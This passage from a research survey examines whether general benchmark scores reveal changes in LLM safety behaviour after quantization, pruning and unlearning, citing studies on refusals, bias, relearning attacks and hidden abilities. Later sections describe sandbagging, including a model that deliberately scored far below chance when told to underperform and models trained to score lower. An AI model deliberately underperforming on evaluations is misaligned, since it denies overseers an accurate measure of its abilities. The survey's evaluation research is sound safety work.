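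The gains match the losses because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Otherwise the losses would be larger, since a model that is mostly right has more right answers to lose, and when a wrong answer changes on a four-option test, only one of the three other options is right. In Llama-2 70B, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices on MMLU averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

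Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression changes 5% of the right answers, so the model loses 30. It also changes 60 (15%) of the 400 wrong answers, and half of those become right, so the model gains 30. It scores 60% before and after, although 60 answers have switched between right and wrong and another 30 have changed from one wrong option to another.

Even a direct test of refusals can miss a change in safety if it reports only an average. A model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests both before and after compression, but now answer five questions about explosives that it used to refuse, and refuse five requests for insulting jokes that it used to answer. It would be more dangerous even though its refusal rate is the same.

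A simple model describes which answers flip. Let $m$ be the margin by which the original model prefers its answer to the alternative, and suppose that compression adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The answer flips when the noise outweighs the margin, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-|m|/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half a standard deviation flips 31% of the time, and one with a margin of two standard deviations flips about 2% of the time.

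*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score other models' answers during training. In all 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below two standard deviations. The formula did worse for general language models acting as judges. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found the same broad pattern. The original model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of one 4-bit version's flips.

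Safety behaviour can change separately from a general score because noise of the same size will barely affect behaviours with wide margins but will disrupt those with narrow ones. This explanation can't be used to predict which behaviours have narrow margins. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusals stayed intact as precision fell while bias in open-ended answers got worse, and argues that safety training gives refusals of openly harmful requests wide margins. In contrast, several of Kadadekar's models lost their refusals while their text quality held up. Both results could be right for the models tested, so anyone compressing a different model would have to test it.

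### Bias under quantization and pruning

Bias is a useful second case because researchers have tested it on far more models. Hua and colleagues compressed ten models in five ways each and ran the resulting 50 versions on 13 bias benchmarks. After correction for multiple comparisons, only 11.4% of the changes in average bias were statistically significant, and they were about as likely to be improvements as deteriorations. But even where the average showed no significant change, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased on two of the benchmarks, and 21% did on a third.

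The 21% figure is less reliable than the 13% to 14%, although it's the one people quote. It comes from open-ended conversations that an automatic judge labelled, and on some open-ended benchmarks only 40% to 55% of the changes this judge reported were real. The 13% to 14% comes from questions with fixed options, which don't need the judge.

Averages also hid opposite changes for different social groups. Across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while biased answers about men rose by 7%. An average over both groups would show much less change than the figure for either group. The paper also reports larger changes, −14.1% and +18.6%, but these come from two different models.

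The direction of change is hard to predict from the method or the model's size. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), one 4-bit quantization method raised the rate of biased answers by 3.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lowered it by 1.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy often changed by a different amount than bias did.

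Pruning can separate the two measures more sharply. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three models by three methods and tested them on the ambiguous half of BBQ, where the right answer is that the question can't be answered from the information given. Their general measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The table shows their results after deleting half of the weights with Wanda, a method that keeps the weights with the most influence on the model's internal activity.

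| Model | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% |

Rath and Maliakkal stress that Mistral's perplexity rose by 3.5% while its stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%. These percentages are on different scales, so the ratio between them means little. It matters more that Mistral gave 52% stereotyped answers, whereas random choice among the three options would give 33%. A model that had only lost the ability to read the question should drift towards 33%, so Mistral had either acquired a preference for the stereotype or begun to show one it already had.

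People quote the Gemma result less, but it matters more for what a drop in general scores shows. Gemma's perplexity worsened by 47% but the model became no more biased, so it would have been wrong to infer from the general decline that its protection against stereotypes had weakened. At 70% pruning, though, its perplexity reached 68 and its stereotyped answers rose to 33%, the rate for guessing, which suggests that the general damage had by then affected this behaviour too.

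This experiment did not measure refusals, so it extends the case only to bias. The nearest evidence on wider safety behaviour is a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that this study found quantization generally safer than pruning across a range of trustworthiness tests.

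### Compression can also strengthen refusals

The literature that Al Hakim and colleagues review doesn't let a developer predict whether compression will weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards. One study found that heavy quantization made models easier to jailbreak but that moderate quantization could make them harder to jailbreak. Another found that quantized models resisted attacks designed on other models better than the originals did, but were more vulnerable to attacks designed directly against them. Others reported that quantization damaged safety training. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety", but their own bias results are less consistent. All five compression methods improved Qwen 2.5 7B's score on one of their measures of stereotyping.

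More recently, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, gave 313 harmful requests to six models at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. Two models never gave a plain refusal at full precision. In the other four, refusals rose by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points at 4 bits. The largest increase is about 11 requests, so none of them proves that compression made a model safer. But none of the four showed the collapse in refusals that Kadadekar saw in Llama 3.2 1B. The two studies used different models and different 4-bit methods, and either difference could explain the contrast.

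### Refusal as a tendency

A defender of the common-factor view can reasonably reply that the view is about abilities, and a compressed model may still recognise a request for a bomb recipe but be less inclined to refuse it. If so, no ability has separated from the others, and the evidence on refusals does not count against the common-factor view.

Answering the reply requires measuring recognition separately from refusal. *Silent Alarm* attempts this by examining a model after it has processed a request but before it starts to answer. The researchers use a *Jacobian lens*, a mathematical tool that estimates which words each layer of the network is ready to contribute to later output. They count how many of the top 100 words at each layer are on a fixed list of 170 terms such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot". They compare the counts for the harmful requests with those for 320 harmless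 ones that contain alarming words. The recognition score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

At full precision, four of the six models scored about 0.97 or higher for recognition. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.895, but an automatic grader still rated 20% of its answers to harmful requests as harmful. That fits the reply, since the model could usually tell the requests apart and often helped anyway. More surprisingly, a Qwen3 4B model with extra safety training scored 0.976, yet the grader rated 35% of its answers as harmful. However, its developers had trained it to warn the user and then offer a safer alternative, and the grader may have mistaken some of those answers for compliance.

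Compressing the models to 8 bits changed the recognition scores by at most about 0.01. At 4 bits, the score for Qwen3 1.7B fell from 0.895 to 0.854, while its refusals rose from 38% to 40% and its harmful answers fell from 20% to 19%. These changes in behaviour are small, but their direction doesn't fit the paper's suggestion that falling recognition gives early warning of harmful behaviour.

The recognition score also doesn't separate noticing danger from preparing to refuse, because its word list includes "cannot" and "apologize", which can be signs of either. One of the six models was a version of Qwen3 4B with the internal direction associated with refusal deliberately removed. Its recognition score was 0.593, compared with 0.973 for the ordinary version. The edit may have destroyed the model's recognition of danger, or it may only have removed the refusal words from the count. The paper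 also claims that 4-bit compression partly restored this model's refusals, but its refusal rate was zero at both precisions.

Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses danger that a model represents without any of the listed words, and that it shows only correlation. To show that a layer causes refusals, they would have to alter the layer and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They also ran no general benchmark. *Silent Alarm* can therefore show that an internal signal related to danger survives compression in most of these models, but not whether recognition of danger changes with MMLU scores.

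Kadadekar also measured the internal direction associated with refusal. It hardly moved in any AWQ or GPTQ version, even in those that had lost most of their refusals. Its similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, on a scale where 1 is identical. The wording of the remaining refusals was more informative, because versions that refused less also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways.

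The reply is therefore partly right. Lost refusals don't show that hazardous abilities can survive a general decline, because none of these experiments measured a hazardous ability. Quantization can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed, but that is evidence about suppressed abilities. The reply still doesn't justify inferring the state of the safeguards from a general score. If a model answers the bomb question, its safeguard has failed, whether the model didn't recognise the request as harmful or recognised it and answered anyway.

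### Small models with public weights

Critics can also object that most of these models are small. The largest model has 7 billion parameters in Kadadekar's study, 9 billion in the pruning study and *Silent Alarm*, and 14 billion in the study of 50 compressed versions. Leading commercial systems are generally thought to be many times larger, and their extra size might give them wider margins on every ability.

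The evidence on model size is mixed. Dutta and colleagues found fewer flips in larger models, but Llama-2 70B still flipped 3% to 8% of its answers at 4 bits. Hua and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These findings may not conflict, because the first concerns right and wrong answers and the second average bias. We can infer little from either result about refusals in a model with several hundred billion parameters.

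All of the main studies used models with public weights, because outsiders need the weights to compress a model and compare it with the original. The studies therefore don't show whether closed commercial models would have refusal losses as large as those Kadadekar found. This limit matters little for people who download small compressed models and run them on their own computers, since the studies tested the kind of models they use.

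### Insufficient but not unrelated

One sound counterexample would disprove the claim that a steady general score guarantees intact safeguards. Llama 3.2 1B comes close to being one, though there are doubts about the software. Mistral's rise in stereotyping after pruning is further evidence against the claim, from a different intervention and a different behaviour. Gemma is a counterexample to the claim that a drop in general scores always brings a decline in protective behaviour. A general score is therefore not a sufficient measure of safety behaviour, whether it holds steady or falls.

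Showing that general scores and safety behaviour are unrelated would take much more evidence. Most of the compressed models in these studies suffered only mild damage, and when general scores hardly vary, even a real relation is hard to detect. Under severe damage the two often fail together, as in Kadadekar's small Qwen model. When Rath and Maliakkal deleted 30% of Mistral's weights at random, its perplexity rose from about 4 to more than 41,000, and random pruning in general left the models choosing answers at chance. Kadadekar explicitly declines to claim that quality and safety are never correlated.

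A large general drop is therefore a good reason to suspect that safety behaviour has changed, though the model could be giving useless answers rather than dangerous ones. A developer can learn very little about refusals from a small drop or none, and testing refusals directly takes little computing time or money. Kadadekar's project, with nearly 49,000 safety answers, took about 150 hours of computing on single graphics cards and \$25 in fees for the second judge.

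## The case that a general drop weakens a claim of selective loss

People who retrain a model to forget a dangerous subject, such as virology, usually claim that the training removed only that subject. If scores on history and algebra fell too, a simpler explanation is that the training damaged the whole model and lowered the virology score as a result.

In the factor model, the target score changes by $\Delta T = \lambda_T\,\Delta g + \Delta u_T$. To claim selective loss is to claim that the second term, which is specific to the target, is negative. A general drop is evidence that the first term is negative, and that term alone might explain the whole fall in the target score. The method may still have removed some virology ability beyond the general damage, but the low virology score is no longer good evidence that it did.

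### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries. Suppose an animal with damage to the temporal lobe can no longer tell objects apart by sight but still can by touch. This is a *single dissociation*, in which one task suffers and another is spared. Hans-Lukas Teuber argued in a 1955 review, *Physiological Psychology*, that this pattern does not show that the injury destroyed something specific to vision, because the visual task might be more vulnerable than the tactile one. He asked for a *double dissociation*, in which a different injury also disrupts touch to a similar degree while sparing vision.

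The earlier formula for an ability, $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, shows how a single dissociation can mislead. Suppose an easy task ($b = -2$) and a hard task ($b = 1$) both depend on the same ability $\theta$, with $a = 1$. If an injury lowers $\theta$ from 2 to 1, success on the easy task falls from 98% to 95%, while success on the hard task falls from 73% to 50%. The larger drop on the hard task may look like a selective loss, but the same decline in $\theta$ causes both drops.

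A second case with the opposite pattern of falls doesn't fully solve this. If $\theta$ falls from −1 to −3, the score on the easy task drops from 73% to 27%, while the score on the hard one drops only from 12% to 2% because it was already near the floor. Tim Shallice, in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), recommended a stricter test, in which the first patient must do better than the second on one task and worse on the other. A single ability can't produce that result, since whoever has more of it should do at least as well on both tasks.

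The standard example comes from memory. The patient K.F., whom Shallice studied with Elizabeth Warrington, could repeat back only about two digits but had normal long-term learning. The amnesic patient H.M. could repeat digits normally but could not form lasting memories of new events, so the two patients did not simply differ in how much "memory" they had lost.

The equivalent for language models would be to train one copy of a model to forget virology and another to forget hacking. Suppose the first copy then scores 35% on virology and 62% on hacking, and the second scores 64% on virology and 33% on hacking. No difference in general capability could explain both results. If we had only the first copy, someone could still object that virology is the more fragile subject.

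David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) that even a double dissociation is limited evidence of separate modules. He damaged a simulated neural network that read words aloud through their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from connections that cleaned up noisy meanings. Damage to the direct connections from spelling to meaning mostly hurt abstract words, while severe damage to the clean-up connections mostly hurt concrete ones, even though the network had no module for either kind of word. Plaut also found that individual lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects.

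Plaut's first finding barely weakens claims of selective loss, which require performance on the target task to have fallen more than performance on other tasks but don't require the model to have a virology module. It does weaken claims to have located virology in a particular part of the model. His second finding matters more here because one training run could look selective by luck, which is a good reason to repeat the run with different random settings.

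### The forget set and its controls

Unlearning researchers call the material they want to remove the *forget set*. The evaluation also needs an adjacent control from related subjects and a general control from unrelated ones. The main test in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses the biology and cyber questions in WMDP as the forget set, MMLU's questions on virology, college biology and computer security as the adjacent control, and the rest of MMLU as the general control.

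The adjacent control can reveal damage that the general one misses. One of the methods tested, RMU, trains a model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity while other text produces roughly the same activity as before. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered general accuracy only from 65.7% to 64.7%, but average accuracy on the adjacent questions fell from 76% to 55%. A developer who checked only the general score would have concluded that RMU did almost no collateral damage.

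Choosing a good adjacent control is difficult. Ataee and Triantafillou require that none of its questions depend on the knowledge being removed, because a drop on those questions would be intended. MMLU's virology questions are close enough to WMDP's that some of them may break this rule. The original model must also score well above chance on the control, because a score near chance has little room to fall.

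A control that is too distant from the forget set makes almost any method look selective. Ataee and Triantafillou also ran a test in which the forget set and the adjacent control were different passages from the same fictional universe. A method called NPO changed Llama's internal sensitivity to the forget text by 13.29% and to the adjacent text by only 0.03%. But when they compared the 10,000 weights that mattered most for each text, the adjacent passages shared 75% of theirs with ordinary encyclopaedia text and only about 54% with the forget passages. They treat the result as weaker evidence of selective unlearning than the same gap on WMDP would be.

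### How TRIAGE classifies the damage

TRIAGE compares a model's internal sensitivity before and after unlearning. Let $L(x;\theta)$ be the model's error in predicting a text $x$, where $\theta$ now stands for the model's weights. The sensitivity of weight $i$ on a collection of texts $C$ is

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

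The term in brackets is the rate at which the error changes when someone nudges the weight slightly. Squaring it and averaging over the texts gives a large value for weights that matter to that material. Ataee and Triantafillou call the list of these values Concept Fisher, or CoFi. If $\theta'$ stands for the weights after unlearning, the relative change is

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert} \times 100\%,$$

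where the double bars give the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. They calculate this change separately for forget, adjacent and general text, and then put each altered model in the first of four classes that fits:

- *No-op*: the change is below 1.5% on all three kinds of text.
- *Globally destructive*: the change on general text is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two changes.
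- *Partially localised*: the change is larger on the forget text than on the adjacent text.
- *Collateral dominant*: the change on the adjacent text is at least as large as on the forget text.

The cut-off of 0.75 comes from the data. On WMDP, no altered model had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any cut-off in that gap would produce the same classes.

Ataee and Triantafillou ran 12 unlearning methods on four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the methods did almost nothing. The table shows eight of the other nine. Each drop is a share of the original accuracy, and the last column gives the percentage points of accuracy on the forget set that came back after a recovery test. (The general column is calculated from the raw accuracies.)

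| Method | Class | Target drop | Adjacent drop | General drop | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Partially localised | 48.4% | 27.9% | 1.5% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 53.9% | 49.2% | 6.5% | 30.2 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 29.4% | 16.4% | 4.3% | 15.9 |
| SimNPO | Collateral dominant | 32.0% | 22.9% | 7.5% | 17.3 |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 9.3% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 5.9 |
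| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 55.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 55.1% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 0.2 |
| LoKU+FILA | Globally destructive | 58.9% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 1.2 |

The evidence for selectivity is strongest for RMU. After correction for guessing, it removed about 86% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the target questions and 41% on the adjacent ones. The 41% is rough because it comes from random subsets of at most 40 questions. The paper also reports results for the full adjacent sets but omits the original model's scores, so the best comparison is with a method that left the model nearly unchanged. RMU scored 74% on college biology, compared with 77% for that method, 49% on virology, compared with 53%, and 58% on computer security, compared with 82%. Most of the loss on adjacent questions was therefore in computer security, and the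 41% average greatly understates how selective RMU was in biology.

Still, the experiment shows only a single dissociation. Each method targeted biology and cyber together, so the experiment could not show biology scores dropping while cyber scores held steady, and the reverse.

### Why gradient ascent can't be compared this way

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the hazardous text, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. It lowered target accuracy by 55.1% and accuracy on adjacent subjects by 57.4%. These figures don't necessarily show that the adjacent subjects suffered slightly more.

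The floor effect makes that comparison nearly worthless. The original model averaged 57% on the target questions and 76% on the adjacent ones, so falling to chance, 25%, would be a relative drop of 56% on the target questions and 67% on the adjacent ones. A method that destroyed every ability would therefore seem to have damaged the adjacent subjects more, by 11 percentage points, only because the model started higher on them.

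The raw scores also suggest that the models' answers no longer depended on the questions. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and a third method, SPUL, all ended at 24.7% on the target biology questions, about 26.6% on the target cyber questions and 40.0% on the adjacent cyber questions. Three different methods are unlikely to leave the same amount of knowledge behind, so all three models probably gave the same letter almost every time. On the full set of 100 computer-security questions, the gradient ascent model got only 28 right, so the 40% probably came from a lucky subset.

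The general control is more useful in this case. After gradient ascent, general accuracy fell from 65.7% to 26.8%, and perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose about a thousandfold. We can be confident that gradient ascent severely damaged the model, but we can't tell whether it also removed hazardous knowledge in particular.

### Relearning and collapse

Ataee and Triantafillou then gave 11 of the 12 altered Llama-3.1-8B models a recovery test. They fine-tuned each one on 50 documents from the forget set, going through them five times. The RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost exactly the original 69.8%. All five models in the two middle classes regained at least 95% of the target accuracy they had lost. (Whether such knowledge had ever left the model is the subject of the next section.)

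The three collapsed models in the test regained almost nothing. An evaluator who ranked the methods only by resistance to relearning would put gradient ascent first, and its developer might advertise it as durable removal. But general accuracy after the attack was still only 28.7%. An unconscious person would also fail a French test both before and after a French lesson, and we wouldn't infer that they had permanently forgotten French.

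A collapsed model can recover, as one version of Zephyr did. Gradient ascent had reduced its general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%, and the same 50-document fine-tuning attack raised it to 54.5%. Target accuracy rose by 16.5 points, a little over half of what it had lost. Fifty documents on biology and hacking can't have taught the model law and history again. Most likely, gradient ascent had broken something that every subject depended on, and the fine-tuning partly repaired it. Two other collapsed versions of Zephyr did not recover, so it is hard to predict from the collapse alone whether a model will recover.

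Ataee and Triantafillou also report that larger internal changes on the target text were associated with greater recovery, with a correlation of 0.76 among the eight Llama models that hadn't collapsed. This seems to be mostly an artefact, because three of those models had barely changed and had nothing to regain. Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.4. Five models are too few to show much, but the result doesn't support the claim.

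### When internal and behavioural measures disagree

All four collateral-dominant methods in the table changed the model's internals more for adjacent text than for target text, while the test scores showed the opposite pattern. Across the 12 methods, the internal gap between target and adjacent material had a correlation of only −0.13 with the behavioural gap. DPO, the most extreme case, changed sensitivity by 17.8% on adjacent text and 7.6% on target text, yet accuracy on the adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%.

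Ataee and Triantafillou leave open which measure is wrong. The internal measure may detect changes that have no practical effect, or the questions may fail to detect real damage. Their perplexity results give some support to the second possibility. After DPO, the model's perplexity was about $10^{28}$ times higher on adjacent text but unchanged on general text. Such a model could hardly write a sensible paragraph about ordinary biology, even if it could still answer four-option questions correctly.

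The results for Qwen3-32B are harder to explain. Ten of the 12 methods left its accuracy on the hazardous questions slightly above the original. One of the ten, gradient ascent, raised its perplexity on hazardous biology text by a factor of about $10^{70}$. It is hard to see how a model that predicts this text so badly could still answer questions on the subject as well as before. One of the two measurements may be faulty, so these results are a poor basis for deciding between the two explanations.

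The classifications are also uncertain. RMU was the only method on Llama-3.1-8B that counted as partially localised, but its changes on target text (7.05%) and adjacent text (6.04%) have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. It was a no-op on Qwen and collateral dominant on Zephyr, so the claim that RMU is selective applies at most to one model and one set of texts.

Ataee and Triantafillou accept that nobody knows where knowledge is located in a model's weights, so they cannot check their internal map against a known answer. A change in sensitivity could mean that the method removed the knowledge, suppressed it or rerouted it. They recommend using the measure to find models that deserve further testing, which seems an appropriately modest use.

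### An attempt to remove one skill

The general control is most persuasive when two methods have the same effect on the target. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove one skill at a time from Llama-3.2-1B. Their method adds a small number of weights and trains them until the model assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers on the target task. A penalty reduces the new weights' effect on ordinary text. For comparison, they used eight existing techniques to find the parts of the model that seemed most important to each task, and added noise to those parts.

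One task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as "Mary" in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Adding noise guided by a technique called causal tracing lowered accuracy on this task by 38 points, and SCALPEL lowered it by 43. Judged on this task alone, the two methods look about equally successful. But the model's average score on 24 varied tasks fell from 50% to 4% with causal tracing, and only to 49% with SCALPEL. These averages show that only the first method destroyed the model.

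SCALPEL lowered accuracy on each of five target skills by 20 to 43 points, while the 24-task average stayed between 47% and 50%. This is good evidence against general damage, but weaker evidence that each removal was precise, because the average would have dropped by only about two points if a single neighbouring skill had fallen from 50% to zero. Fu and colleagues could have used the five removals to test for a double dissociation, such as whether removing translation spared moral reasoning and removing moral reasoning spared translation. In their main comparison, they give only the average.

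The numbers also look unstable. SCALPEL has a setting, the rank, that limits how complex the added weights can be. At a rank of 2, accuracy on common-sense questions fell by 21 points, but at ranks of 1, 4 and 8 it fell by only 3. Each task had 20 to 40 test questions, so some of this variation is probably noise. The target and general scores also came from different tests. The target score recorded whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, which is almost exactly what the training was designed to prevent. The general score came from answers the model wrote out. A model could lose its preference between two listed answers and still write the correct one.

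### Ruling out general damage in an alignment experiment

The same confounder affects experiments that try to make a model behave better. A model that has become incoherent will probably give harmful advice less often, because it gives less usable advice of any kind.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes such a case. Before the usual later stages of training, the researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a special context, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice with the word present, and tested it with the word absent. In one version, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but not the documents. On six broader tests of misaligned behaviour, the rates were 17%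 and 41%.

The documents might have taught the model to confine its bad behaviour to the special context, as the researchers intended, or they might have damaged the model. Its normal scores on the eight general benchmarks mentioned earlier make severe damage unlikely, but they can't rule out a narrower problem, such as the model having learned less from the fine-tuning.

The experiment has another useful control, because the researchers rewrote the dangerous advice in a distinctive style, such as German, Shakespearean English or capital letters. The models still learned the style and used it in other settings, although how often varied with the style. A model that had learned little from the fine-tuning should have failed to learn the style too. The style is a better adjacent control than any of the eight benchmarks because it comes from the same training examples as the harm. In one of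 the broader tests, a judge also marked incoherent answers separately so that the researchers wouldn't mistake them for misalignment or good behaviour.

A simpler technique reduced risky advice more than this method did. It tells the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, so that the model learns to do so only when instructed. The experiment still shows how to use a general score properly. The score supports the claim by making one rival explanation less likely, and other controls are needed to address the rest.

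### An impaired target is still impaired

A regulator who wants to know if a model can help someone make a pathogen may not care whether the loss was selective. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B can't answer questions on hazardous biology. It can't answer questions on history either, so the loss isn't selective, but that doesn't make the loss in biology less real or the model more useful to a terrorist.

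This reply seems correct. A general drop refutes a claim of selective loss but not a claim of specific loss. Selectivity matters mainly to a developer who wants to sell a safe and still useful model, or to a researcher who wants to know which unlearning method works.

One exception is a faulty test setup, which lowers scores without any loss of ability. This exception doesn't apply to the collapsed Llama model, because its perplexity on ordinary text also rose, and perplexity doesn't depend on choosing an answer letter.

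The other exception is a general fault that someone can repair. Fifty documents restored most of the collapsed Zephyr model's general accuracy and about half of its lost accuracy on the hazardous questions, so an attacker would not have to teach it hazardous biology from scratch. If a model's weights are public, a specific loss that depends on general damage may last only until someone repairs that damage.

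## The case that a low score may hide an ability

The repaired Zephyr model suggests that a score can collapse while much of the ability behind it survives. Training may suppress an ability, so that the model keeps the knowledge but no longer shows it in its answers. A model may also have the answer but fail to give it in the form the test requires, or withhold it because of an instruction or earlier training. On this view, a fall in a general or specific score doesn't establish a loss of ability until someone has seriously tried to restore the score and failed.

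An extremely low score can even be evidence that the ability is present, though hidden abilities seldom leave such a clear sign. Gan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to get about 20% of 250 four-option questions right, and it got 1.2% right. Someone who picked letters without reading the questions would average at least 23.7%, because even the least common correct letter is right that often. To score so far below that, the model must have identified the right answers and avoided them.

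### A model trained to score lower

Gan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model with an artificially lowered score fails in the same way as a naturally weaker one. They assembled 1,985 test items: 495 in mathematics, 499 in coding, 492 multiple-choice reasoning questions and 499 tool calls, in which the model must write a structured command with the right function name and arguments.

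To compare failures, they needed to know how hard each item was. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version they used, the chance of success follows the earlier formula for an ability, $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Each item has its own difficulty $b$ and steepness $a$, which is called the item's *discrimination*.

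Suppose a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of one item and one unit below that of another. If both items have a discrimination of 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering the easier item correctly and a 27% chance of answering the harder one correctly. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 95% and 5%. The fitted abilities and difficulties are the ones that make the observed answers most likely.

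The difficulty estimates came from only six Qwen models, each run at two temperatures. Gan and colleagues therefore used the estimates only to sort items into easy, medium and hard.

Gan and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights for Qwen3.5-4B on answers written by Qwen3-1.7B, a weaker model from the same family. The altered model's weights are $W + \alpha U$, where $W$ is the original weights, $U$ is the learned change and $\alpha$ scales that change. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 restores the original model, and high values lower its score. They used half of the reasoning questions to choose settings that would lower the score to 71.1% and 53.3%. On the other half, the model scored 72.2% and 55.9%, missing the targets by an average of 1.9 points, though they tested only those two targets.

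The table shows accuracy on the reasoning questions at a setting where the altered model scored about as well as the weaker one. The last row gives the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model got it right.

| | Original 4B | Altered 4B | Naturally weaker 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 88.7% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Easy | 98.2% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| Medium | 94.9% | 79.7% | 86.7% |
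| Hard | 62.1% | 41.4% | 15.2% |
| Correlation with difficulty | −0.52 | −0.35 | −0.60 |

The altered model failed more easy questions than a naturally weaker model would, but still answered more of the hard ones correctly. A random loss of right answers would have given a correlation of −0.27, so its failures were closer to random than to the weaker model's. This matters for safety because hazardous work is usually difficult. Someone who compared only total scores would consider the two models equal, although the altered one is much better at hard questions.

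The correlations probably exaggerate the difference. Both unaltered models in the table were among the six whose answers determined the difficulty ratings, so a question could count as hard partly because the 1.7B model got it wrong. That may be why this model scored below chance on the hard questions. The altered model's answers did not affect the ratings.

### Errors that fell on one letter

This is the model mentioned earlier that came to answer D almost regardless of the question. At the dial's most extreme setting, 97% of its new errors were Ds. The same method made two Llama models favour A. Even at the setting in the table, the altered model chose its most common letter for 46% of the questions the original had got right, compared with 27% for the weaker model.

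Before choosing a letter, the model gives each option a numerical score. At a mild setting, the extra weights raised the score for D by 1.14 on average and changed the others by at most 0.4. The answers that changed were mostly ones where the original model's top two scores were close. Its first choice had led its second by 1.07 on the questions where the answer changed, compared with 4.99 on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the options but left the letters in place, the model still answered D on 66.5% of the questions, so it was responding to the letter rather than the content.

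They then estimated the average shift on half of the questions and subtracted it on the other half. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, against 89.4% for the original model. They report that this recovered 52% of the loss, but it works out to 56% from these figures. The correction recovered 59% with a second set of extra weights, trained differently, but only 37% and 41% at milder settings of the first set. Still, a large part of the apparent loss came from a preference for one letter. The rest could be lost ability or another kind of suppression.

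The altered Qwen model failed in much the same way as the weaker one on the tool calls, where there was no single letter to favour. Gan and colleagues measured the difference between the two models' error distributions as 0.09, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). They couldn't establish whether this holds outside the Qwen family, because the small Llama model they used for comparison got only 5.4% of the tool calls right.

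But natural-looking errors don't show that the ability is gone. The original weights remain, so setting the dial on the added weights to zero restores the model's skill with tools as fully as its reasoning. Gan and colleagues state that they measure how a model fails, not what it may still be able to do.

The dial setting also transferred badly. A setting that should have cut performance to 60% of the original left it 17.4 points too high on a public test of tool calls and 11.1 points too high on a coding test. If the target had been a hazardous ability, the developer would have overestimated how much the intervention had reduced it. Two benchmarks are too few to estimate a typical error, and all the altered models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

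### Facts that disappear and return

Gan and colleagues lowered the scores on purpose, but ordinary fine-tuning can also hide knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that when a model's performance drops after new training, it has often kept its knowledge but lost *task alignment*, the readiness to apply that knowledge to the task. In their experiments with synthetic data, the first few training steps on a new task could disrupt this alignment.

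Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more clearly in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall all the facts. They then trained it on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those in B but not those in A. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly declined. Since the model never saw A again, the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. Someone who tested the model only when recall was lowest would have concluded that it had forgotten them.

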